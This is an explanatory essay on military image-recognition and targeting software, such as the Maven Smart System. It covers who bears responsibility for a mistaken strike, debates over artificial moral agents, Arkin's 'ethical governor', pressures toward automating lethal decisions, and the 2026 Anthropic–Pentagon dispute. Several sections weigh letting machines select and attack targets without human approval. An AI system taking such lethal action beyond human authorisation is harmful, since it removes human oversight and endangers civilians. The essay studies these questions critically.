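Militaries argue that image-recognition software lets a few people do the work of many and spares civilians and soldiers by making attacks more precise.

There is reasonable evidence for the first part. Probasco interviewed people who worked on the Maven Smart System and observed one of the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed it. The corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Missouri search for missile sites, a smaller and more controlled test, also saved a lot of time. Other claims are less well supported. For example, an anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

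The exercises measured how efficiently soldiers found practice targets and fired at them, so they could not show how the system affects civilians. CSIS says the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures measure speed. Army leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to examine every target independently, each would have 36 seconds. That may be enough time to assess a missile site but not a suspected training camp.

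There is very little public evidence on whether the software has saved civilian lives, though there are good reasons to think it could. It might detect a child whom a tired analyst overlooks, and analysts who spend less time collecting data have more time to study it. Cukor said that collection took 97% of analysts' time before Maven. Whether civilians benefit depends on whether commanders use the saved time to examine each target for longer or to attack more targets. The Army's goal and the pace of attacks in Iran suggest that they have mostly chosen to attack more targets.

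The Pentagon could test the claim without revealing how the software works. It could mix past strikes whose outcome it knows with sites that analysts rightly rejected, then have one group of analysts review them with Maven and another without it. The most important result would be the share of civilian sites that each group approved.

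## Who answers for a wrong strike

The operator could mistake the wedding for a training camp, leading a commander to approve a strike and a drone crew to kill the guests. Robbins says that the operator retains all of the responsibility, but "responsibility" has several meanings. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers because their safety was his job, and he was responsible for the wreck because he caused it. A storm can also be responsible for a wreck in this causal sense, without being morally or legally to blame.

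The table applies four of these meanings to the strike on the wedding.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer for the wedding strike |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | What helped to bring about the deaths? | The alert, the operator's report, the commander's approval and the crew's missile |
| Holding a duty | Whose job was it to prevent the mistake? | The operator had to check the alert, and the commander had to verify the target |
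| Deserving blame | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | It depends on what each person knew and could have done |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court punish or order to pay? | It depends on the law, and a state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty |

A person can bear one kind of responsibility for a strike without bearing the others. The commander who ordered the Kabul strike helped cause ten deaths and had a duty to verify the target, but in December 2021 the Pentagon said it would punish nobody. It had offered the family condolence payments, which the US military makes without admitting legal liability.

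Robbins's full phrase is "responsibility for decision making", so he probably means the duty to decide. On that reading the claim is nearly right, because deciding whether to dismiss the alert is the operator's job and no part of it is the software's. But having that duty does not mean the operator deserves all the blame for a wrong decision, or even any of it. Blaming one person also does not necessarily reduce the blame another deserves. If the operator and the commander both approve a site without looking at the evidence, each may be fully to blame.

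### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for an act only if they had control over it and either knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applies these conditions to machines. He argues that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A manual for the camp-detection software would have to include its error rates, because without them an operator does not know how much to trust an alert.

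The operator in the wedding case did not know the people were wedding guests. This is an excuse only if a reasonable effort would not have revealed it. An operator who ignores a newer image in the file is at fault for not knowing what it shows. An operator who passes a site on, believing there is a one-in-ten chance it is a wedding, has an even weaker excuse, because they knowingly risk other people's lives.

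Luck complicates these judgements. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, describe a neighbourhood where almost every driver rolls through a stop sign. If a child runs in front of one car, people blame that driver far more than the others, who were just as careless. The same could happen to reviewers. In the worked example, 88% of the sites that pass two independent checks are real camps, so a third reviewer who approved every site without looking would usually be right. An agency that objects to careless reviewing only after a strike kills civilians will miss most of it. Planting false alarms among the sites sent for review would reveal it earlier.

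St Amant and colleagues also quote a definition under which a morally responsible person is open to demands for justification. By that standard, an operator who says the software flagged the site has explained only why they looked at it, and should also be able to say why it seemed to be a camp.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that learning machines will cause some harms that nobody can fairly be held responsible for, which he calls a responsibility gap. One of his examples is software that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who is wrongly diagnosed may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame if everyone knew the software's limitations beforehand. In his view, society can either give up such machines, which he considers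 unrealistic, or face the gap.

He briefly considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because the software is meant for places without experts, and because nobody would need it if an expert were always available. The second reason does not hold for satellite searches, because people can check the alerts even though they cannot search every tile. A human check can therefore put someone in control of each strike even if nobody could have predicted which tiles the software would flag.

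Designers can be responsible for a system's error rate even if they cannot predict individual errors. The engineers do not know which tiles will cause false alarms, but they can measure the rate and tell the agency. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

Sparrow (2007) gives the best-known military version of the argument in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He asks whether a court should try the programmers, the commander or the machine, and finds serious problems with each answer. The more autonomous the machine is, the less the people who built it or sent it can answer for what it does, and it is hard to see how the machine itself could be held responsible.

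Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He holds that someone must be able to answer for every death in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He also holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. He accepts that having a human approve each use of lethal force avoids the problem in the short to medium term. Robbins's operator could be that human, but only with enough control and knowledge to give the relatives a real answer.

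Other writers deny that there is a gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who answers for an autonomous weapon because it already distributes responsibility. This works well for commanders, whose duties are on record, but less well for engineers at a private company, who are outside the chain. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the gap depends on the incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. This is easy to accept for the camp software, because giving a tile a high score is not a decision to kill anyone.

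A few philosophers think future robots could deserve blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that would lead a robot to correct itself after people criticised it. Such robots are a long way off, according to the essay. Engineers can retrain a camp detector after a mistake, but it cannot understand criticism.

The law could also fill the gap by making someone liable without fault. The Gradient discusses the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that commanders who order the use of autonomous robots could be strictly liable for any wrongful harm. Commanders would then have a strong reason to be careful, but a court might punish one who had done everything right. In IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher discusses the law professor Neha Jain's survey of other legal doctrines.

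Command responsibility, an existing doctrine, makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. It may not help the families at the wedding, because an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, so there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

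Danaher warns that people who want to punish someone for a robot's actions may look for a scapegoat. The operator is an obvious candidate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

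*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to prevent a crash, but looks responsible afterwards. Robbins likewise calls it unacceptable that Tesla holds the person at the wheel responsible for crashes.

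The person in the crumple zone may also be partly to blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. US accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. The driver's inattention was a serious fault, but also a foreseeable result of the job Uber had given her.

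A rule that names the operator as the responsible person formally closes the responsibility gap. But if the operator has no time to check anything, the rule creates a crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for errors they had no chance to catch.

The operator is also only one of many people involved. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite a study that identifies 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. Information and duties differ from stage to stage, and it may be impossible to attribute the result to any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that complex computer systems make it even harder to reconstruct who was responsible.

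### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. One of these, tracking, requires a system to respond to human moral reasons, as Robbins summarises it. If a fact would change a person's decision, it should change the system's output in the same way. Robbins imagines software that labels someone a terrorist because they download extremist magazines and search for ways to avoid surveillance. A human who learned that this person was writing a doctoral thesis on counter-terrorism would withdraw the label, and the software should too.

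If a training camp and a wedding look identical from orbit, the software gives them the same score, because the most important fact is not in the image. The software alone therefore fails the tracking condition. The whole process can still meet it if someone asks the local police who is at the site and the answer can stop the strike. The software's failure is also not a serious defect if an alert only means that someone should take a closer look, since both sites warrant a closer look.

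An agency could test the whole process with matched pairs of similar-looking sites, one a camp and the other a wedding. If reviewers forwarded the camp and rejected the wedding in 45 of 50 pairs, they would be distinguishing camps from weddings fairly well. Reviewers who treated both sites alike in most pairs would be failing to do so, even if they had high overall accuracy from dismissing nearly every alert.

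The tracing condition requires someone to understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and to recognise that others may justifiably hold them to account. That person does not have to know how the software reached a particular output.

This condition can fail when the necessary knowledge is split between people. The engineers may know that only one alert in 220 is real, but not that commanders treat alerts as evidence. The commander knows that people will die, but may not know the error rate. Tracing responsibility is even harder if the records are poor, as with the strike in Iraq where Central Command said it did not know whether AI had been involved.

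An operator may also meet the tracing condition when the process fails to track. The operator may understand the software and accept responsibility for the result, but still have no way to find out about the wedding. The operator can then answer for deciding to act without that information, but could not have made a well-informed decision.

Van Diggelen and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring humans to make all moral decisions and ruling out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome. Taken literally, this would prohibit Robbins's software, because its alerts influence which places people consider attacking. Their requirement that people have enough time, information and awareness of the situation is more workable and permits alerts.

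### Robbins's case against relying on explanations

Many governments and companies want AI systems to explain their outputs, so that a person can check the reasons and overrule bad outputs. Robbins accepts that explanations can be useful. If an autonomous weapon struck a wedding, for example, an explanation could help prevent the next mistake. But he argues against a general requirement for explanations, for three reasons.

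He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter for a reason when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. A strike likewise needs a justification whether or not software was involved. Requiring all software to explain its decisions would also rule out useful software that carries little risk, and he cites the emergency-call software Corti as an example.

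His most original argument is what he calls a Catch-22. To judge whether an explanation is acceptable, a person must already know which considerations should count. But anyone who knows them can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning. He imagines software that puts someone on a terrorism watch list because the person is Muslim, lives in a poor neighbourhood and likes *The Godfather*. An analyst who can see why this explanation is terrible already has some idea of what a good one would contain.

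The argument is too strong. People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. They may also know which considerations count but be unable to turn them into rules for a computer. For example, people can recognise a tent but can't easily specify which patterns of pixels show one, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task. An explanation could still help the operator judge an alert. If the software highlighted a road and ignored the tents, the operator would have good reason to distrust the alert.

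Robbins is right, however, that an explanation of the software's output may not justify a strike. The explanation might be that the image closely resembled the software's training images of camps. This would explain the alert, but the commander needs evidence about the people at the site.

### Fixing the software's limits in advance

Robbins proposes "envelopment", a term he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher works well because it does a narrow task inside a closed box, while a humanoid robot washing dishes in a kitchen might mistake a tablet computer for a plate. Robbins wants people to know five things about a system before they use it: its training data, its inputs, its possible outputs, its function and the boundaries within which it operates. He thinks that people who know these things can often accept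 not knowing how the system reaches each result.

He does not apply the proposal to his satellite example. The table shows how an agency might do so.

| What the agency fixes | Possible limit for the camp software | A use that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Confirmed camps, weddings and herders' camps in one desert region | Searching a forest |
| Inputs | Satellite images with a resolution of 0.3 metres | Coarser images or drone video |
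| Outputs | A message that tents and vehicles have appeared, with a probability | A recommendation to attack |
| Function | Finding places for an analyst to examine | Confirming a target |
| Boundaries | A named area, with no direct connection to a targeting system | Sending alerts straight to a strike team |

Written limits on where the software may be used would make it easier to assign blame. A commander who used software trained on desert images in a forest could not plead ignorance if the agency had ruled out that use. If the engineers had described the training data falsely, they would bear much of the blame.

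Even if a system accepts only permitted types of image, an image can show something unlike anything in the training data, such as a wedding in an unusual place. Robbins argues that where new situations are possible, the system's outputs must be incapable of causing harm. A request to look at a site nearly meets this standard, but only if nobody treats the request as evidence that the site is a target. He also admits that a system can stay within its limits and still perform badly or serve a bad purpose.

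### Whether "training camp" is already a judgement

At the end of his dissertation, Robbins hypothesizes that the machine outputs that need explanations are evaluations with morally significant consequences, such as those that lead someone to detain or shoot a suspected terrorist. As part of this hypothesis, he suggests that machines should not produce value judgements.

Yee points out that people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the word "terrorist". They would have much less reason to disagree about "training camp". Calling a site a training camp is therefore a factual claim, though it goes beyond what the image shows, and adding "terrorist" makes a judgement as well.

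Existing military software has used similar labels. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, notes that people labelled 150,000 images in 38 categories to train the early Project Maven software, with "ISIS pickup truck" reported as one of the labels. Suchman distinguishes the precision with which a weapon hits its target from the validity of choosing that target. A missile aimed at a wedding can hit it precisely even though the wedding was not a valid target.

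Robbins's example therefore seems to break his own rule, since its software looks for "terrorist training camps". He could fix this by having the alert describe only tents and vehicles. But a label without value judgements can still be dangerous. For example, a false claim that members of an armed group train at a site could lead to the same deaths. If a procedure treats every "training camp" as an approved target, applying the label is in effect a decision to attack, whatever the engineers intended. Even with a neutral description, someone has to choose the threshold for an alert, and that is a moral choice.

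### One strike, three operators

The following versions of the strike are invented. In each, the software flags a wedding, the operator reports it as a training camp, and the commander approves a strike that kills the guests.

An operator has six hours to decide on a strike, with the past week's images and a local police report available. The images show an empty field until the previous day, and the police report mentions a wedding. The operator opens neither. This operator had control and could easily have learned the truth, so deserves serious blame.

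The commander had a separate duty to verify the target. If the operator falsely reported that independent sources had confirmed the camp, the commander may have a partial excuse. If the operator reported only the alert, approving the strike was a serious failure. The designers helped cause the deaths, but they deserve little or no blame if they disclosed the error rates and built the software only to find places worth examining. The state must investigate the strike and compensate the families, whoever was at fault.

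The operator might deserve no blame if the police had lied and said that a militia was training at the site, and the images fitted their story, because a careful operator might have made the same mistake. The operator would still have to explain the decision and help correct the record.

The operator has only the alert to go on and sees each flagged image for ten seconds. At this pace, one person could review all 2,009 alerts in the worked example in about five and a half hours. Ten seconds may be enough to choose places for further study, but anyone who treats that choice as confirmation of a target makes a serious mistake.

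Most of the blame here falls on the commander who set the pace, or who knew about it and relied on the result. The commander made that choice earlier, with time to think, just as a drunk driver who cannot brake in time is to blame for having decided to drink and drive. Van Diggelen and colleagues call control through earlier decisions "prior control", as opposed to control at the moment the problem arises. The designers share the blame if they offered only "confirm" and "dismiss" buttons and knew that confirmed sites would go to a targeting team.

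The operator may be to blame too. Someone who reports a site as confirmed, knowing they had no chance to check it, misleads the commander. The operator is less to blame if they would have been punished for refusing, and may not be to blame at all if nobody told them that a strike could follow. The state has to change the arrangement as well as compensate the families, because punishing this operator would still leave the next one with only ten seconds to check a site.

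The designers tell the agency that 90% of alerts are real camps, and the agency repeats this to the operator, but the true figure is 0.45%. The operator spends an hour examining the site and finds evidence that is ten times as likely at a real camp as at a false alarm.

| | Odds of a camp before the evidence | Odds after it | Probability of a camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the figure the operator received | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% |
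| With the true figure | 9 to 2,000 | 90 to 2,000 | 4.3% |

The operator reasoned correctly from the false figure and probably deserves no blame, at least at first. That excuse weakens with experience. If 90% of alerts were real, three in a row would all be false only about once in a thousand times. An operator who kept seeing such runs should question the figure, but can do so only if the agency reports whether earlier alerts were real.

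The designers deserve most of the blame if they lied about the system's precision. They would still be negligent if they accurately reported its precision on a test in which half the tiles contained a camp, but presented that figure as the precision to expect in a real search, because competent engineers know that camps are far rarer there. The commander should have asked what the test measured and compared the reported precision with the agency's own results. A commander who knew the true precision and concealed it would be more to blame than the operator who trusted the reported figure.

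The state chose the software and carried out the strike, so it owes the families a duty that it cannot transfer to the company that supplied the figure. It may try to recover money from the company. Under international law, states are responsible for unlawful acts by their armed forces, even if no soldier has committed a crime.

Families may still find no court that will hear their case. Relatives of Salim bin Ali Jaber, the cleric killed in the drone strike at Khashamir, sued the United States for a declaration that the strike had been unlawful, but sought no money. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it considered the strike a political question that judges could not review. The relatives did not get an answer about who was responsible and why, which Sparrow thinks such families are owed.

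## Must the moral decision pass to the machine?

In every version of the wedding strike so far, a person approved the attack. Robbins used the camp example to show that people can keep making this decision. He was responding to what he took to be machine ethicists' claim that the moral decision must pass to the machine, though that claim does not appear in several of their texts.

### What machine ethicists wrote

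Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite Wendell Wallach for the view that robots with moral decision-making abilities "will become a technological necessity". Wallach and Colin Allen also called artificial moral agents inevitable "in a weak sense". Their book *Moral Machines* (2009) distinguishes between operational and functional morality. A gun with a childproof lock has operational morality because its designers considered children's safety. A machine with functional morality can itself assess a situation in moral terms and respond to it. Wallach and Allen thought engineers would need to build functional morality into machines as the machines became more autonomous. By their definitions, the camp software has only operational morality, because it applies a threshold that the agency chose.

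The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four groups in 2006. An ethical-impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, such as the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers built it to, like a cash machine that gives out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent uses moral principles to work out what to do, and a full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will, like an adult human. Moor thought future machines would probably have more control and autonomy, and more powerful machines would need more powerful machine ethics. He did not say that anyone would have to hand over decisions about killing to them.

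Matthias Scheutz went further, claiming that building morally competent robots is "the only way to minimize human harm". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people normally make dangerous machines safe in simpler ways. Lift doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. They give a similar answer to Allen's argument that complex machines need "ethical subroutines" because their designers cannot predict what they will do. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move in the board game Go either, but this was harmless because the program could only play Go. An agency can similarly limit what the camp-detection software is able to do.

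The writers mostly argue that if people let machines act on their own where they can harm someone, the machines will need some way of taking morality into account. Many of these writers also expect people to build such machines. Someone could accept both points and still want a person to approve every strike.

### The dilemma in steps

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's dilemma has four steps.

1. A machine in a morally salient context either has a moral role or does not.
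2. Having one is not inevitable, because some machines already do useful work there while a person makes the moral decision.
3. A machine without one is nothing new and does not need moral reasoning.
4. Inevitability is therefore no reason to build artificial moral agents.

Step 2 gives one example of a machine used by a human who makes the moral decision. This example refutes the claim that every machine in a morally salient context will have a moral role, but not the claim that some will.

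It could be almost certain that some machines will decide on strikes even if nobody is forced to let them. Suppose each of 20 states has a 1% chance per year of letting machines decide. A particular state then has an 18% chance of doing so within 20 years, but if the states act independently, the chance that at least one does is 98%. On average, between three and four of them would. "In a weak sense, inevitable" would fairly describe this situation, though Allen and Wallach may have meant something else by it.

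This weak inevitability does not give any state a reason to hand over its own decisions. Some people will inevitably drive drunk, but that does not justify doing it. The inevitability may still be a reason to study how such machines could behave less badly, as drunk driving is a reason to build safer cars. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that the operator's decision about the camp must pass to the software than to research in machine ethics.

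### Replies from 2019

Eight machine ethicists and commentators answered the critique in a joint paper, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They wrote separate contributions because they did not agree, and their views on inevitability follow.

| Writer | View on inevitability |
|---|---|
| Susan and Michael Anderson | The need for machine ethics is inevitable, because people are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter morally |
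| Adam Poulsen | Nobody has to build artificial moral agents, but health care will need them because there are too few carers |
| Ben Byford | It is too late to keep autonomous software out of ethical decisions |
| Fabio Fossa | A machine takes on a moral role whenever people fully automate a task that calls for moral judgement |
| Erica Neely | People will probably go on to build general AI, which is likely to need moral reasoning |
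| Alejandro Rosas | Robots will need moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move around freely |
| Alan Winfield | Explicit ethical agents are not inevitable |

The Andersons say they do not hold the view that the critique attributes to machine ethicists. They think people may not want machines to make ethical decisions in some cases, such as when there is no agreement about what is right, and they recommend keeping humans in the loop in those cases. A strike on a suspected camp is plausibly one of them, because governments and lawyers disagree about whether a state may kill recruits who are months away from any attack. The Andersons' test therefore seems to leave the decision with a person.

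They disagree with Robbins more about blame. Their ethical machines would make and act on decisions without being responsible for them, and the people who designed and built the machines would ultimately be to blame for bad behaviour. Robbins gives all the responsibility to the operator, but neither rule fits every version of the wedding strike.

Byford praises Corti as an example of people and software working together, but he argues that waiting for a person to decide is often impractical because there may be too much data or too little time. His examples include self-driving cars, stock-market algorithms and drones. He cites research suggesting that people may not stay alert in an automated car, in which case it would be safer never to hand control back to them at short notice.

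The argument that people cannot review all the data applies to the search for camps but not to the strike, because a commander has only a few sites to examine. Speed also matters little if the tents will still be there next week. Even where people are too slow, the machine does not necessarily have to reason about ethics. An automated car can brake for anything in its path because engineers decided in advance that it should, which makes it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

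Fossa argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a human does it, giving the whole task to an autonomous machine gives the machine a moral role. He does not consider Corti a counterexample, because it is not autonomous and cannot send an ambulance. In his view, it would become an artificial moral agent only if the emergency service replaced its operators with software.

This is a good objection to step 2. Allen, Wallach and the Andersons were mainly discussing machines that act on their own, and neither Corti nor the camp software does. Both leave the decision to a person, so neither is evidence of what a machine would need without one. But Fossa's point is also conditional, and he agrees that a human always decides first whether to automate the task. He adds that it would be naive to expect people to make that choice for purely moral reasons. For instance, a designer could program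 a machine to stop whenever it met a moral problem, but fewer customers would want it.

Neely accepts that Corti probably doesn't need moral agency, since its task is so narrow. Her argument concerns machines with general abilities, which would face many kinds of situations, some morally serious, and could not wait for a person each time. She finds it implausible that development will stop before it produces such machines. Rosas likewise thinks the robots of 2019 could do without moral reasoning, because their programmers could turn moral principles into simple rules for a limited set of facts.

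Military systems, including Maven, now use general-purpose language models. But being able to make a decision is different from having the authority to make it. A lieutenant may judge a strike as well as a colonel and still need the colonel's approval. Greater ability removes one reason for withholding authority from a machine, but someone still has to grant that authority.

Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, agreed with the critics. In 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes, so he thought it was too early to call for a halt to commercial development, which had not begun.

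Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan gave a fuller defence of artificial moral agents in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), arguing that there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly. They also wanted to replace blanket arguments for or against such machines with discussion of which kinds are appropriate, where and for what purpose. Someone who accepts their defence can therefore want a moral agent in a care home while rejecting one that orders strikes.

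Wallach holds roughly two compatible views, that machines with some moral abilities are coming and that states should forbid using them to make life-and-death decisions. In a 2013 essay, *Terminating the Terminator*, he proposed that the US president declare that weapons able to initiate lethal force on their own violate the laws of war. He considers it wrong in itself to leave such decisions to machines, which lack empathy and cannot weigh civilian deaths against a military aim.

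### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, offered a moral reason for giving machines more of the decision. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot has no fear or anger, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is certain. Arkin also hoped robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people ignore information that contradicts what they expect, as the crew of the Vincennes did before shooting down an airliner.

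His evidence about soldiers included a 2006 survey in Iraq by the US Army's medical command. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by kicking someone or damaging property needlessly.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It would sit between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks, and would check each proposed attack against a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. A single violation would block the attack. Even if there were no violation, the governor would require a positive order to use force against that kind of target. It would then estimate the harm to civilians and look for a weapon and a firing position that reduced it. If no option kept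 the harm within the permitted limit, the machine would not fire.

After an attack that did more harm than expected, another component would increase a number that Arkin called "guilt". As the number passed set levels, the machine would lose the use of its weapons, beginning with the most destructive. An operator could override the governor but would first have to accept responsibility for doing so.

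One of Arkin's test cases resembles the wedding. In 2006 a US drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in rows at a funeral in Afghanistan, and US forces did not fire because their rules prohibited attacks on cemeteries. The governor also withheld fire in a simulation of a similar situation.

The governor can do this only if its data already identify the place as a cemetery. This is the main difficulty for Arkin's proposal, and Noel Sharkey pressed it early on. A machine that cannot tell civilians from fighters cannot apply a rule about them. If the camp software labelled a wedding as a training camp and estimated that no civilians were present, the governor would not prohibit the strike, because it would be applying the law correctly to false information. In the mistaken strikes at Kabul and al-Majala, the attackers' main problem was also their mistaken beliefs about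 the target, and there is little sign that anger or fear for their own lives made them fire.

The estimate of civilian harm raises a different problem, because the governor needs a numerical limit on acceptable harm. The law gives no formula for proportionality, so a person would have to choose the limit beforehand, perhaps without knowing who would be at the site or why the attack mattered. The machine would then be applying that person's moral judgement in circumstances the person had not seen.

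Arkin accepted much of this. He did not claim that any existing robot could meet his standard, and he expected robots to be used first in narrow missions alongside soldiers. He later supported a moratorium on such weapons until researchers could show that the weapons did better than people. His comparison with soldiers is reasonable, because killing fewer civilians would be a serious advantage. But comparing a machine alone with a soldier alone leaves out a third option, in which a person decides whether to strike and a governor can only refuse permission.

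Suppose 10 of the strikes proposed in a campaign are aimed at civilian sites, and a commander would stop six of them while a governor would stop five. Replacing the commander with the governor would let five mistaken strikes through instead of four. Requiring both to approve each strike would let only two through, if their errors were independent. Their errors would not be independent if both relied on the same wrong map, and requiring two approvals would also block some justified strikes. Still, Arkin's argument supports letting a machine stop a strike at least as well as it supports letting the machine order one.

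### Jamming, speed, numbers and rivalry

Armed forces may give machines more control without deciding whether machines are good at ethics. Four practical pressures to do so matter most, and they affect a strike on a camp differently from a battle between two armies.

| Pressure | Where it is strong | Strike on a suspected camp |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed links | Drones near a front line | Weak, unless the group or an ally can jam the drone |
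| Speed | Defence against incoming missiles | Weak, because a camp usually stays for weeks |
| Numbers | Large groups of drones, or millions of images | Strong for the search, weak for the final decision |
| Rivalry | War between well-equipped states | Indirect, because weapons built for such a war can also attack camps |

In Ukraine, both armies often try to jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. One response is software that follows a target over the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen it. Another is to control the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable, which can be many kilometres long and is not affected by radio jamming. With either method, a person still chooses the target. Jamming is a reason to let software choose only if the drone has to search for a target after losing contact, and a drone looking for a camp could return to base instead.

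Militaries have less choice about handing decisions to a machine when an attack arrives within seconds. A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away will arrive in less than half a minute. Since about 1980, navies have therefore used guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically, with a person who can stop them. But in 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near Kuwait, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the aircraft as a missile. The battery's crew had very little time to question the classification.

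Large numbers of weapons can overload the people supervising them. If 1,000 drones each need one decision an hour and a decision takes two minutes, supervising them takes at least 34 people working without a break. A commander with five operators could allow 18 seconds for each decision, launch fewer drones, or let the software decide. Whoever chooses to buy more drones than an army can supervise is also deciding how closely people will examine each attack.

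Rivalry can push states towards an outcome that none of them wants. Suppose each of two states rates the outcome 3 if both keep human approval of strikes and 2 if neither does. If only one automates, it gains an advantage and rates the outcome 4, while the other rates it 1. Each state then does better by automating, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. But this result depends on the size of the advantage. If automating alone were worth only 2.5, perhaps because the machines made serious mistakes, a state that trusted its rival to keep human approval would keep it too.

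An agreement could help in both situations, but it would be hard to verify. The same drone might wait for approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that an inspector could not see from outside. States would also have to trust each other not to change the setting once a war had begun.

None of these pressures forces anyone to automate a strike on a group of tents that will still be there next week. The danger is that an army will buy weapons for a war against a major power, get used to approving targets quickly, and then bring the same equipment and habits to strikes on suspected terrorists.

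### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 fully automated strikes became an issue in a contract dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied the military with its language model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses.

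Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest public record of the negotiations. The two sides began discussing a new deployment in autumn 2025, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he told Anthropic's representatives that he found their concerns understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree.

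Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive explained its refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

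Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is therefore mainly about timing. Wallach would oppose a machine that chose its own targets even if it made fewer mistakes than people. Amodei might accept such a machine if it had proper oversight.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon's stated objection was to letting a supplier set limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. Government lawyers were also concerned that the restrictions could leave the military unsure how it was allowed to use Claude and might disable systems during an operation, according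 to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

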